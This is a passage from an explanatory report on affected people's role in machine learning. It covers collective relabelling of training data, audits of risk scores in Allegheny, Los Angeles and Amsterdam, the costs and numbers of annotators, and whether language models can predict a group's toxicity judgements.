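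The method fits recommender systems better, because a click, a like or a skipped song is itself the label. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulation in which users added the same song to their playlists. This made an industry-scale model for extending playlists recommend the song more often, with little effect on other recommendations. The study left an app for coordinating real participants to future work. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models users who raise their ratings of items that a minority likes, but one of its tests assumes that 80% of the readers of popular books join in. Ben-Dov and colleagues think this kind of help from the majority is unlikely.

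Karan (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action With Two Collectives [crosspost]*, points out that fans organise to promote new versions of Taylor Swift's songs. People can therefore coordinate their behaviour on a platform, at least when the task is simple and they enjoy it. Reporting a label chosen by a ranking algorithm is more demanding.

*Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) suggests that users who have no control over the training data alter their inputs to the finished model instead. The collective finds a small change to the inputs by querying the model, and members apply it whenever they use the system.

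### Whether a firm would filter the changes out

Ben-Dov and colleagues did not test their method against a firm that tries to counter the relabelling. A simple filter for unusual labels might miss many of the flips, because the method picks members who resemble majority people labelled 1. But a firm could check the labels against other records, such as references or a skills test. It could also learn of the plan through the collective's recruitment.

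Some ordinary training methods weaken collectives without targeting them. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, studied differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a model and adds random noise during training. In simulations on four datasets, stronger privacy meant that a collective needed more members to succeed. Stronger privacy also made the firm's model less accurate, which would be a drawback if a firm used it as a defence. The researchers found no specific evidence that firms use differential privacy to block collectives. Their simulated groups planted a marker in their data, such as a small dash every 20 words of a CV, so the results may not apply exactly to a minority that only changes labels.

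The number of members a collective needs also depends on which algorithm the firm uses, according to *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues, 2024). A collective that doesn't know the algorithm can't be sure what that number is.

### Who pays for the misreporting

The members who flip their labels bear most of the risk, while the whole minority shares the benefit, so every member has a reason to leave the flipping to others. The risk can be small, as when someone plays songs they dislike and gets worse recommendations for a while. But someone who claims a skill they lack could lose a job, and a false answer on an official form could be a crime.

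The relabelling can also harm other people. In the invented example, the model misclassifies 11 fewer skilled applicants as unskilled, but 13 more unskilled applicants as skilled, 9 of them from the majority. An employer may hire some of these 13 instead of better-qualified applicants.

Whether flipping a label counts as misreporting depends on where the original label came from. If a prejudiced manager recorded that someone lacked a skill, changing the label may correct the record. The experiments can't distinguish such a correction from a false claim, because their measures of error and unfairness assume the original labels are true.

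Members may also make mistakes. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) simulated job applicants who agreed to insert a particular character into their CVs every 20 words so that a model would recommend them for a chosen career. When some used the wrong character or put it in the wrong place, the success rate could fall from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group that supplied 0.25% of the data, with 10% of its members making mistakes, did better than a group twice as large in which 40% did.

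### When two groups pull in different directions

Any group can use these methods, including one that wants to undo a minority's gains. In the invented example, two majority members in the middle band could reverse the result by changing their labels from "skilled" to "not skilled". Few people would do that on a CV, but they would lose almost nothing by leaving a hostile rating on a recommender system.

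Groups can also clash by accident. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, simulated two groups that planted different characters in their CVs to reach different careers. Each group succeeded nearly every time when it acted alone, but success could drop to about 25% when both acted. This was probably because the software that prepared the text for the model treated the two rare characters as identical, which gave one signal two conflicting meanings. One group then needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed. With a different pair of characters, the second group's presence helped when few people took part.

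The researchers found a similar conflict in simulations with film ratings. A group that promoted some films and a group that demoted others hindered each other, even though the researchers had drawn the two groups from users with very different tastes.

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extend the theory to any number of groups that plant signals. Leaving out the allowances for sampling error and imperfect training, group $c$ can count on success with a particular signal if

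$$\alpha_c\, p_c > \sum_{d \neq c} \alpha_d\, \Delta_{c \to d} + \alpha_0\, \Delta_{c,0}$$

Here $\alpha_c$ is the group's share of the data and $p_c$ is the proportion of its data that carries the signal. Each $\Delta$ measures how strongly another group's data link that signal with a different label, and the last term does the same for people who belong to no group. Suppose a group supplies 2% of the data, all of it carrying one signal, and a rival with 3% attaches the same signal to a different label. The left side is 0.02 and the right side at least 0.03, so the smaller group has no guarantee. If both groups wanted the same label, the larger group's term would be negative, which would help the smaller group.

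A group can calculate a useful bound for itself if it knows something about the other groups' combined size and strategy, but otherwise it has to assume the worst case.

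## Review of public-sector risk scores by the people they rank

Public-sector risk scores are harder to check than toxicity filters, where people who disagree can read the post and judge it for themselves. A child-welfare score, for example, may predict whether a child will enter foster care, but the agency that uses the score also decides which children go into care. Families can't relabel the records the model learns from, because agency staff write them, but they can dispute whether the score should predict entry into foster care at all.

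Testing a risk score against a county's own records can't reveal the county's mistakes, just as testing a toxicity filter against outsiders' labels can't reveal the outsiders' mistakes. If caseworkers have been too quick to remove poor families' children, a model that copies their decisions will look accurate. A model trained on past welfare investigations has the same problem, because investigators decided whom to examine and what counted as suspicious.

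Affected people can sometimes supply a better outcome for a model to predict. Pearson writes in *Want less bias in medical AI?* that a model that learned from patients' own reports of knee pain doubled the share of Black patients' knees that qualified for replacement. Child welfare has no equivalent, because nobody can observe how a child would have fared if the county had made the opposite decision.

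### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016 to help hotline workers decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. State law already requires an investigation of alleged abuse or severe neglect. The tool estimates each child's probability of entering foster care within two years and converts it into a score from 1 to 20, where each step covers 5% of the cases in its test data. Hotline workers see only the household's highest score or a label based on it.

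Parents and their lawyers suspected that the tool penalised disability. Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press report about a complaint filed with the US Justice Department on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability, who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. Youth Today ran an Associated Press interview with a couple whose baby was taken by the authorities after she arrived at hospital severely dehydrated and malnourished. The couple believed the tool might have flagged them because of their disabilities. Such suspicions are hard to test from outside, since many families don't know that the county uses a score.

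The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a data science non-profit, obtained anonymised records and the model's weights from the county. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* reports their 2023 findings.

One problem was the rule for combining children's scores. The auditors imagine a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. If someone reports possible neglect of the five-year-old, who has the lowest score, the household still counts as high-risk because one score is 18 or higher and at least one child is under 16. The county then investigates unless a supervisor overrules the tool.

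A larger family has more chances of a high score. About 15% of children score 18 or more, so if siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with three children would have at least one such score with a probability of

$$1 - 0.85^3 \approx 0.39$$

Siblings probably have similar scores, which makes the real effect smaller. In the county's data, the rule labelled 33% of Black households and 20% of non-Black households as high-risk. Family size did not explain the gap, because Black households also scored higher on average than non-Black households with the same number of children.

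The developers had mostly tested the tool on individual children, although the county applied it to households. They had also checked its accuracy separately for each race. Such a check shows whether Black children who were later removed scored higher than Black children who were not, so the tool can pass even if it scores all Black children too high. The auditors compared children across races and found that the tool performed significantly worse for Black people.

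The auditors also objected to data that marked a family forever. A parent who had once been in the county jail carried that record into every later score, whether or not a court had convicted them. The records were unevenly spread:

| Record held by anyone in the household | Black households | Non-Black households |
|---|---|---|
| Ever in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Ever on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
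| Ever eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |

The auditors retrained the tool without these records to test whether it needed them. The original model had an AUC of 0.739, which means that it scores a random child who was later removed above a random child who was not about 74% of the time. The AUC was 0.737 without the permanent markers, and also 0.737 when only the juvenile probation data were left out. Leaving out the behavioural health records, which can reveal a disability, also made little difference to the AUC. Those records had added up to three points to the scores of people whose other data were identical.

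This is strong evidence that the county could have dropped the disputed data with almost no loss by its own standard, but weaker evidence that doing so would have made the tool fair. Among referrals with at least five people, the tool recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of the others. Removing the permanent markers narrowed that gap only from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6.

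The AUC also doesn't show which children were in danger, since it measures how well the tool predicts the county's own decisions. The auditors warn of a feedback loop in which a high score can lead to an investigation and then a removal, which appears to confirm the score. This loop can't have affected the records they studied, which date from 2010 to 2014, before the tool existed, but it could distort any test on later cases.

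The auditors were researchers and advocates, not the families the tool scored. They cite earlier research in which affected people suggested better hiring and training of caseworkers, changes to state law, and a different relationship between the agency and the community, none of which would require a better model.

The audit had no documented effect on the tool. The county had not commented by the time the audit was published, despite two requests. A newer version of the tool was already in use, and to the auditors' knowledge it still contained several of the disputed choices. The only measured improvements came from versions that the auditors retrained themselves. HRDAG (2023) reports that the Justice Department shared the concern about parents with disabilities.

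### Deciding who gets housing in Los Angeles

In Los Angeles, community members helped choose what a risk score would predict. The city's homelessness services used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to rank people for scarce housing. In 2018 an official committee on Black people experiencing homelessness asked for research on whether the questionnaire treated them fairly. Black people made up 9% of the area's population but 30% of those without a home.

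Rice and Young (2025), in *AI-Augmented Prevention Science Needs Community-Engaged Prevention Science*, describe the project that followed, which their research centre ran from 2020 to 2023. The researchers set up a community advisory board of 21 people. Nearly three-quarters had experienced homelessness, and many worked for homelessness services. A second group of about 15 consisted of agency leaders, funders and members of the 2018 committee. Both groups included Black people who had experienced homelessness.

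The researchers presented several possible outcomes for the model to predict, and the groups settled on a combined measure. A person counted as vulnerable if, within two years of answering the questionnaire, they had any of the following:

- emergency or inpatient treatment at a county health facility
- a mental-health crisis that a county facility treated
- a jail booking or probation
- a diagnosis of a substance use disorder at a county facility
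- death

This outcome still depends on people's contact with institutions. A sick person who avoids county hospitals may appear to be doing well, and jail bookings partly reflect where the police patrol. But in Los Angeles a predicted jail booking moves someone up the queue for housing, whereas in Allegheny a family's jail record made an investigation more likely. The main concern in Los Angeles is therefore a false negative, in which the tool overlooks a vulnerable person.

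The researchers trained the model on 71,747 completed questionnaires, which they linked to records from eight county agencies. They used LASSO regression, a method that looks for the weights $\beta$ that minimise

$$\text{prediction error}(\beta) + \lambda \sum_k |\beta_k|$$

where $\beta_k$ is the weight on question $k$. The second term penalises every weight, so the method drops a question unless it improves the predictions enough to justify the penalty. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter questionnaire. If two questions provide much the same information, the method may keep only one.

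The community had asked for a shorter assessment, so the researchers first offered one with nine questions. Both groups objected that it left out important signs of drug use and mental illness. The researchers then reran the method on 1,000 random resamples of the data and showed the groups every question the method had kept at least once. The final version had 19 questions.

Rice and Young report that the 19-question version was 11% more accurate than the nine-question version on data held back for the final test. The measure of false negatives fell from 5.9% to 0.7% for Black clients and from 3.2% to 0.2% for Latino clients. These results don't show how much the new tool improved on the original VI-SPDAT. Rice and Young also don't define the percentages precisely. The false-negative figures may be differences between groups, since a tool that missed only 0.2% of vulnerable people would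 be extraordinarily good.

The community deserves credit for rejecting a version that the researchers had been ready to use. But the extra questions came from the statistical procedure, and a researcher who disliked the short version could have run it alone. The comparison shows that 19 questions worked better than nine, but not whether the community chose better than experts would have.

Community members also worried that many clients, particularly Black people, women, and gay and transgender people, didn't trust the interviewer enough to mention drug use, prison or abuse. Board members rewrote the worst questions, voted on alternatives and tested the chosen wording in role-play. Nine local organisations then tried the new version, and both staff and clients found it acceptable. The accuracy figures can't reflect this work because they come from answers given to the old wording between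 2015 and 2018.

The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority has since moved to adopt the tool. When Rice and Young published their account, nobody had measured whether the tool changed who got housing.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam followed its advisers' suggestions about Smart Check, an algorithm meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, but not their advice to abandon it. The city began designing the algorithm in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and make fewer mistakes. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing.

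Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the Smart Check model and the city's test results. The model was trained on past investigations, so its labels recorded investigators' opinions, which the city admitted were open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

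In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. According to the city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. The council considered it discriminatory to treat age and some other characteristics as signs of fraud, and complained that the plan lacked transparency and democratic control. It also argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when so few applications had anything wrong with them.

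The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports and two other news organisations, quotes the council's estimate that about 3% of welfare applications were fraudulent. At that rate, even a fairly good model would flag more honest applications than fraudulent ones. For example, a model that catches 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones would flag 24 fraudulent and 97 honest applications out of 1,000.

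The city removed age and other variables that might introduce bias, then continued the project. Neither the city's account nor the journalists' analysis isolates how these changes affected the model's fairness.

The first test, on recent applications, showed that removing sensitive characteristics was not enough. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports shows how much the verdict depends on the measure:

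| First version of the model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with no real problem who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants with no real problem | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, Dutch applicants fared worse. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

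To reduce the gap, the data scientists reweighted the training cases. Among applications labelled investigation-worthy, they gave those from people with Western nationalities more weight and those from people with non-Western nationalities less. They did the reverse for the other applications. A standard formula for this kind of correction is

$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

where $g$ is the group, $y$ is the label and $P(g,y)$ is the share of cases with both. Suppose the data contain 100 people from each group, and investigators labelled 40 of the Western group and 60 of the non-Western group as worth investigating. Each of the 40 gets a weight of 1.25 and each of the 60 a weight of 0.83, so both sets count as 50 cases. The model can no longer gain by associating nationality with the label, but any wrong label is still there.

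In tests, the correction almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but it widened the gap in false alarms between full-time parents and other people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model might still discriminate against smaller groups, such as migrant women, even if it treated migrants fairly overall.

The city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, and the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model also increased the number of investigations. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold for flagging applications could have prevented this increase, but has no such simple explanation for the new bias.

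The city reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method in the trial, with fewer false alarms, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. But Lighthouse Reports found that the model was hardly any better at finding applications worth investigating. The disagreement is difficult to resolve because the model replaced the caseworkers' initial check during the trial, leaving no parallel human decisions for comparison. Either way, the results did not support the confident claims on the *Researchworthiness* page of the city's public Algorithm Register that the model chose cases better and treated groups more equally than staff did.

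In November 2023, 20 months after the Participation Council had asked for the project to end, the responsible city official ended it because the city couldn't rule out discrimination. The city describes the council's role as crucial, but the trial results and de Zwart's advice seem to have been the immediate causes. In January 2024 the city government abolished the council itself, saying an evaluation had found that the system wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). It planned a replacement and intended to consult organisations that represent benefit recipients in the meantime.

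### Does public involvement improve the science?

Matias and Price (2025) argue in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* that participation can make evaluations more accurate, whereas critics often treat it as ethically desirable but scientifically risky. Matias and Price identify five stages at which the public can help.

The first is equipoise, a term from medical research for genuine uncertainty about which option is better. According to HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability*, Matias and Price use it for situations in which people who disagree or are unsure commit to a shared process and accept its result. Their examples include truth commissions and the allocation of donated organs. Amsterdam never reached equipoise with its Participation Council. The council thought the experiment itself violated people's rights, so it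 had no reason to accept the result.

The next stage is measurement, where affected people can notice that a record misses something important. HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* gives an example from Chicago, where the police published summaries of complaints against officers but for years withheld the full text. After a court ordered its release, hundreds of volunteers read and categorised complaints, and data scientists trained a model on their labels to sort the rest. The volunteers classed some complaints as sexual assault that the police summaries had listed as something more routine, such as an improper search. They were replacing an institution's labels for its own conduct, which families in Allegheny had no means to do.

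At the explanation stage, participants suggest why a system behaves as it does. Matias and Price draw on a Reddit experiment in which users helped develop and test a theory of how people's fact-checking affects what a recommendation algorithm promotes.

The Allegheny audit is the example for inference, the step from data to conclusions. It revealed racial differences that the developers' accuracy figures had hidden. At the final stage, interpretation, participants can tell researchers about events that the data don't record, such as a change to a platform halfway through a study, whose effects researchers might otherwise attribute to the experiment.

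Matias and Price also respond to the objections that participatory findings don't generalise, that they are subjective, that amateurs' data are unreliable, and that participation costs too much. They mainly reply that practitioners of participatory science have long dealt with these problems.

There is a good case that local knowledge matters, because an AI system's results depend on the people and organisations around it. In Allegheny, for example, the household rule that widened the racial gap was part of how the county used the scores. A finding from Allegheny may therefore not hold in a county with a different rule.

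Experts also make subjective judgements when they build risk scores. Amsterdam's project manager said there was "too much emotion" in the Participation Council for it ever to approve Smart Check, but the city had itself made a value judgement when it chose which measure of fairness to equalise. The Allegheny developers had described one of their thresholds for selecting variables as "rather arbitrary". Participation can bring more people into such judgements, but it doesn't remove them.

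Matias and Price point out that volunteers can produce robust data when the work means something to them. This is plausible for the Chicago volunteers, but it doesn't show how often two of them would have put the same complaint in the same category. The Los Angeles project held about 24 meetings over three years, and whether that was worthwhile depends partly on results nobody has measured yet.

Very little of the evidence compares reviews with and without participants. The paper is a perspective that reviews earlier research and draws on cases from more than 15 years of the two researchers' own work. In these cases, participation coincided with a useful discovery, but no separate team evaluated the same system without participants. The Allegheny audit compared versions of a model rather than methods of review, and professional researchers did the analysis. Price's conclusion that "the data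 are clear" is therefore too strong. The cases, like the users' audits of Twitter's cropping software, show that public involvement can reveal important errors, but they don't show how often experts with the same access would have missed them.

### When the answer is not to use the system

A more basic disagreement is whether reviewers may reject a system altogether. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) observes that participation usually begins after developers have defined the problem and the criteria for success, which leaves communities little room to question what the system is for. The Participation Council could influence which variables Smart Check used, but its members wanted the city to stop scoring applicants.

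They object to using people's past records to decide who deserves suspicion, so their objection doesn't depend on the trial's results or the model's accuracy. De Zwart made a similar argument, and asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people entitled to benefits who had never applied. That would use much the same technology for a purpose that recipients might welcome. The Allegheny auditors also questioned whether counties should use such tools at all, and declined to say what accuracy or fairness scores would make one acceptable.

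The main argument against refusal is that the alternative may be just as unfair. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it returned to a process that, according to the city's own analysis, was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. A data scientist who had worked on the model pointed out that returning to the old process was also a decision. In Allegheny, however, hotline workers who overrode the tool's recommendations made the racial gap smaller than it would have been if they had always followed them. Whether refusal leads to fairer treatment therefore depends on what staff do without the model.

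Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, didn't regard the caseworkers' bias as a reason to keep the algorithm. She told the journalists that the council had always called the old process discriminatory. The city promised a report on bias in caseworkers' decisions, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

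## Costs in time, money and strain

A community's ratings can be surprisingly cheap. Suvarna and colleagues paid the 828 raters of *ModelCitizens* at least $16 an hour, and raters spent about 25 to 28 minutes on the work. At 27 minutes each, the pay in dollars comes to

$$828 \times \frac{27}{60} \times 16 \approx 5{,}960$$

or about 15 cents for each of the roughly 40,000 ratings. Outsiders gave half of those ratings, so the community's own judgement cost about $3,000.

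This estimate assumes one session per person, but the labelling ran in two phases, with the bare statements first and the conversations later. If everyone did a 25-minute session in each phase, the total would be about $11,000, or 28 cents a rating. Both figures leave out Prolific's fees, the researchers' time, and the work of the group members who checked whether about 5,000 machine-written conversations were plausible.

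### What workshops cost

Workshops take far more of each person's time. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) describes a project by Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds datasets with people who have experienced online abuse or work with its victims. Tattle brought together 23 people, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, to write 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing how safely language models handle hate and sex-related crimes. They met online for six 90-minute workshops.

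Tattle paid 1,200 rupees an hour, about $13.50. Fewer people came than it had budgeted for, so it shared out the leftover money, raising the pay for each workshop from about $20 to about $30. If all 23 people had attended every workshop, their pay would have come to about $4,200, or $2.10 a prompt. Writing a prompt takes more thought than rating a post, so this price isn't directly comparable with 15 cents. It also excludes the cost of the staff who ran the workshops and the counselling Tattle arranged.

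Accounts of other projects give a better idea of the time involved than of the money:

| Project | Participants | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ModelCitizens* | 828 | About 27 minutes each | About 40,000 ratings |
| Tattle's Hindi prompts | 23 | Up to 9 hours each | 2,000 prompts |
| Wikibench trial | 12 | One week | 757 labelled edits |
| News of gender-related violence | 79 | About 10 months | New categories and about 430 sets of labels |
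| Los Angeles housing assessment | About 36 | About 24 meetings over three years | A 19-question assessment |

The table understates the work because it leaves out the staff who recruited the participants, translated the materials, ran the meetings and revised the categories afterwards. A developer budgeting for a workshop project therefore has little information beyond the participants' pay.

*Who and What? (2026)* supports collecting many labels per item, which is the cheaper method, but warns that even this could exclude research groups with little funding. It suggests using existing datasets to find the kinds of item on which annotators' backgrounds matter, and spending the money on those items.

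### How many raters a post needs

A project that saves money by hiring fewer raters gets more random error, even if every rater is careful. (Recruiting people who don't represent the group causes a different error, which extra ratings from the same people can't fix.) Suppose a share $p$ of the group finds a post toxic. The chance that a majority of $n$ randomly chosen members says so, for odd $n$, is

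$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If 60% of a group finds a post toxic, a majority of three raters from that group will call it toxic only about 65% of the time. With nine raters the figure is about 73%, and with 25 it is about 85%. *ModelCitizens* used three ingroup raters per post, so their majority would misstate the group's view on about one such post in three.

Posts that most people agree on need far fewer raters. If 90% of the group finds a post toxic, a majority of three randomly chosen members will also find it toxic 97% of the time.

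If 60% of a group would label a post the same way, it takes about 65 raters from that group for a majority vote to match the group's view 95% of the time. At 15 cents a rating, collecting that many ingroup ratings for every post in *ModelCitizens* would cost about $66,000. It would also take nearly 9,000 people if each gave 50 ratings, and recruiting them might be harder than finding the money.

Few projects need that much certainty about every post. In training data, random errors partly cancel out over thousands of examples, so a model can learn a group's general view even when many individual labels are wrong. Errors matter more in a test set, where a wrong label makes a good decision count as a mistake. IndieLabel, the auditing tool, needs only about 20 ratings from each user because it predicts the rest.

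### More posts or more raters

A developer who can afford 2,500 ratings for a test set could buy one rating for each of 2,500 posts, or 25 ratings for each of 100 posts. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations to compare how well each choice distinguishes two models.

For each simulated item, they set the probability $\beta$ of each possible answer, based on patterns in real datasets, and drew the human raters' answers from it. Model A drew its answers from the same probabilities, so it imitated people as well as possible. Model B drew its answers from

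$$\gamma = (1-\varepsilon)\beta + \varepsilon\varrho$$

where $\varrho$ is random noise and $\varepsilon$ is how much of it the simulation mixes in. Model A is better by design, so a reliable test should prefer it.

The researchers compared several ways of scoring the models. Accuracy checks whether a model's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer. Total variation compares the full spread of answers, by adding up the differences between the share of raters and the share of the model's responses that gave each answer. With 2,500 ratings, 20% noise and the answer patterns of a toxicity dataset, the two measures preferred model A this often:

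| Raters per item | Items | By accuracy | By total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

Accuracy works best here with many items and one rater each. When each model also gives many answers per item, model B's noise averages out and its most common answer usually matches model A's. The two models probably also tie often when there are only ten items. Total variation can still detect the noise, because it uses the minority answers that a majority vote discards.

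Across the five real datasets, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to detect 30% noise by at least one measure. The best allocation for the smallest budgets nearly always had more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing? (2024)* had found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible than collecting fewer responses on more items.

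*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a later summary for general readers, concludes that the usual one to five raters are often too few. That is good advice for measuring a range of opinion, but it is too sweeping for accuracy, where one or two raters per item often gave the best result in Korn and Welty's own simulations.

The figure of 1,000 ratings is also optimistic. It applies to a fairly large difference between models and treats every rating as independent, but one harsh rater may judge dozens of posts and push all those labels in the same direction. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, allowed for this by resampling real ratings in the batches people had given them in. On the toxicity dataset, detecting 30% noise then took 2,500 ratings instead of 500 by accuracy, and 1,000 instead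 of 500 by a measure of the full spread of answers. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, accuracy couldn't reliably detect 20% noise even with 50,000 ratings.

This is a problem for small community projects, in which the same few people often label everything. The researchers left demographic subgroups to future work, so their figures don't show how many ratings a developer needs to compare a model's performance for two communities.

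The best way to allocate ratings also depends on whether they are for testing or for learning what people think about a large collection. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting (2026)* used three datasets of emotion labels to examine how well a few people's labels predict a whole panel's answers. A second extra label on the same item was worth only about a third to two-fifths as much as the first. For covering a whole collection, spreading the budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was significant in 14.

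A developer of a toxicity filter might therefore sensibly buy a few ratings for each of many training posts, and many ratings for each post in a smaller test set if the aim is to learn where the community is divided. If the developer only wants a single accuracy score, the test set should have more posts instead of more ratings per post. The *ModelCitizens* test set had 669 posts with three ingroup ratings each. The simulations suggest that about 2,000 posts with one rating each might have distinguished the models better, but they would not have shown disagreement within the group.

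### The strain of the work

Reading hatred aimed at oneself is a strain that an hourly rate doesn't measure. About 40% of the posts in *ModelCitizens* were toxic by the ingroup's labels, so a typical rater saw about 20 toxic posts in under half an hour. The share was 48% for posts about Black people. The researchers warned raters about the content and gave them a guide to mental health resources.

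Tattle did more to limit the harm. Contributors could open the documents only during the workshops, held at most once a week. They worked in groups so that nobody had to face the material alone, and a mental health service offered them counselling from therapists trained in trauma. These precautions are reasonable, but Chandhiramowuli and colleagues don't measure whether the precautions reduced distress. They also add work, since six short workshops take more organising than one long day.

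Workshop organisers ask participants to explain abuse as well as recognise it, whereas a rater on Prolific can just choose a number. In a separate Tattle project, contributors to a list of slurs had to point out that some insults aimed at women also demean sex work as a profession, and they proposed a new category for this. Such explanations are among the main benefits of a workshop, but they require participants to teach others about harm that they or their communities have suffered.

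The payment method determines whether that teaching is paid for. In an earlier project, Tattle paid contributors by the task to label about 8,000 tweets. For the Hindi prompts, it paid by the workshop so that people who contributed mainly by talking earned the same as those who typed.

Helping to improve a filter may also take contributors away from problems they consider more serious. Some of Tattle's contributors were journalists who had faced physical violence, and one asked why online abuse was even a problem worth solving.

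Feedback tasks can be tiring even when the content is harmless, as many participants in the loan studies found. The researchers now recommend giving people an hour instead of the 20 minutes allowed in the first study, which would triple the pay for each participant at a fixed hourly rate.

### Pay in the data industry

Tattle paid about ten times the usual industry rate in India, which implies that a commercial data worker there earns around $1.35 an hour. Low pay is common elsewhere too. Fairwork, a research project that rates employers, assessed 16 online work platforms in 2025 and found that only four paid at least the local minimum wage. An experienced data worker who had started her own firm told Chandhiramowuli and colleagues that new companies quote very low prices to win contracts, so firms that want to pay fairly lose out.

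Community projects face price competition because funders compare their prices with the industry's. Tattle learned that its proposal for the Hindi prompts looked expensive. The funder, the industry consortium MLCommons, accepted it as a pilot, but Tattle doubted that anyone would pay for a larger dataset made the same way.

The participants' pay hardly justifies that reluctance. Tattle covered two of the consortium's 12 categories of hazard. At the same rate, paying participants for all 12 would cost about $25,000, a small sum for an association of technology companies. Staff time might be a better reason to call the method expensive, but there are no published figures for it.

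Most of the contributors were satisfied with their pay, and many cared more about the cause than the money. One, an assistant professor, described the money as an extra and acknowledged that not everyone could afford to see it that way. Another past contributor turned down the project because the pay was too low. A project that relies on goodwill can end up with people who don't need the money. It can also hide the cost of the work, as happened when volunteers in Wikipedia's labelling campaigns reviewed thousands of edits without pay.

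### Can a language model take the group's place?

The most obvious way to save money is to ask a language model what members of the group would think. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence for this approach in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They used 120 online comments, each of which at least 50 members of the relevant group had judged toxic or not. They asked models what percentage of women, for example, would find each comment toxic. One answer from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's judgements.

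This is less impressive than it sounds, because three to five people give a very rough estimate. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, one woman's yes-or-no answer estimates that share with an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Averaging $k$ women's answers reduces the error to $0.24/k$. A model that is always wrong by 25 percentage points has a squared error of 0.0625, about the same as the average of four women's answers.

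The model's advantage is that its answers barely change from one attempt to the next, while individual people's answers vary a great deal. For the same reason, asking the model again hardly improves the estimate, but asking more women steadily does. With 25 women, the typical error in this example would be only about 10 points.

The models also predicted the group's view better than people did, including members of the group. This is useful to developers who have been asking outsiders to guess. It doesn't mean that a model understands the group better than its members do, since members who answered for themselves reported their own opinions correctly.

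Amin and colleagues found that, on a dataset of chatbot conversations, the model's error in predicting people's judgments grew as the group became more specific, for instance from college-educated people to college-educated Black women. The error also tended to be larger for less common racial groups. They also found that human guessers significantly outperformed most models at identifying which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Letting a model reason before answering often made its estimates worse, because it began to apply a definition of toxicity instead of predicting what people would say.

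Other studies show that instructing a model to play a member of a group can backfire. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* tested 23 openly available models on politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. Without a demographic profile, their judgements best matched those of White and college-educated annotators. Adding a profile tended to move the models towards the views of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most strongly on offensiveness. Profiles that combined two characteristics made this worse.

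For example, four women in the study rated a Reddit comment about laws on women's bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When researchers told a large Llama model to answer as a woman, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on the offensive end. Four ratings are too few to show what women in general think, but a developer who relied on the model would not have known that any woman objected.

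*The Ghost Annotator (2026)* found a similar imbalance across regions. On three of its four datasets, models agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

These results conflict less with those of Amin and colleagues than they seem to. Estimating what percentage of women would object is a different task from answering as a woman, and the studies used different models and measures. Both sets of results show that models are less reliable for minorities.

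### Flattening a group

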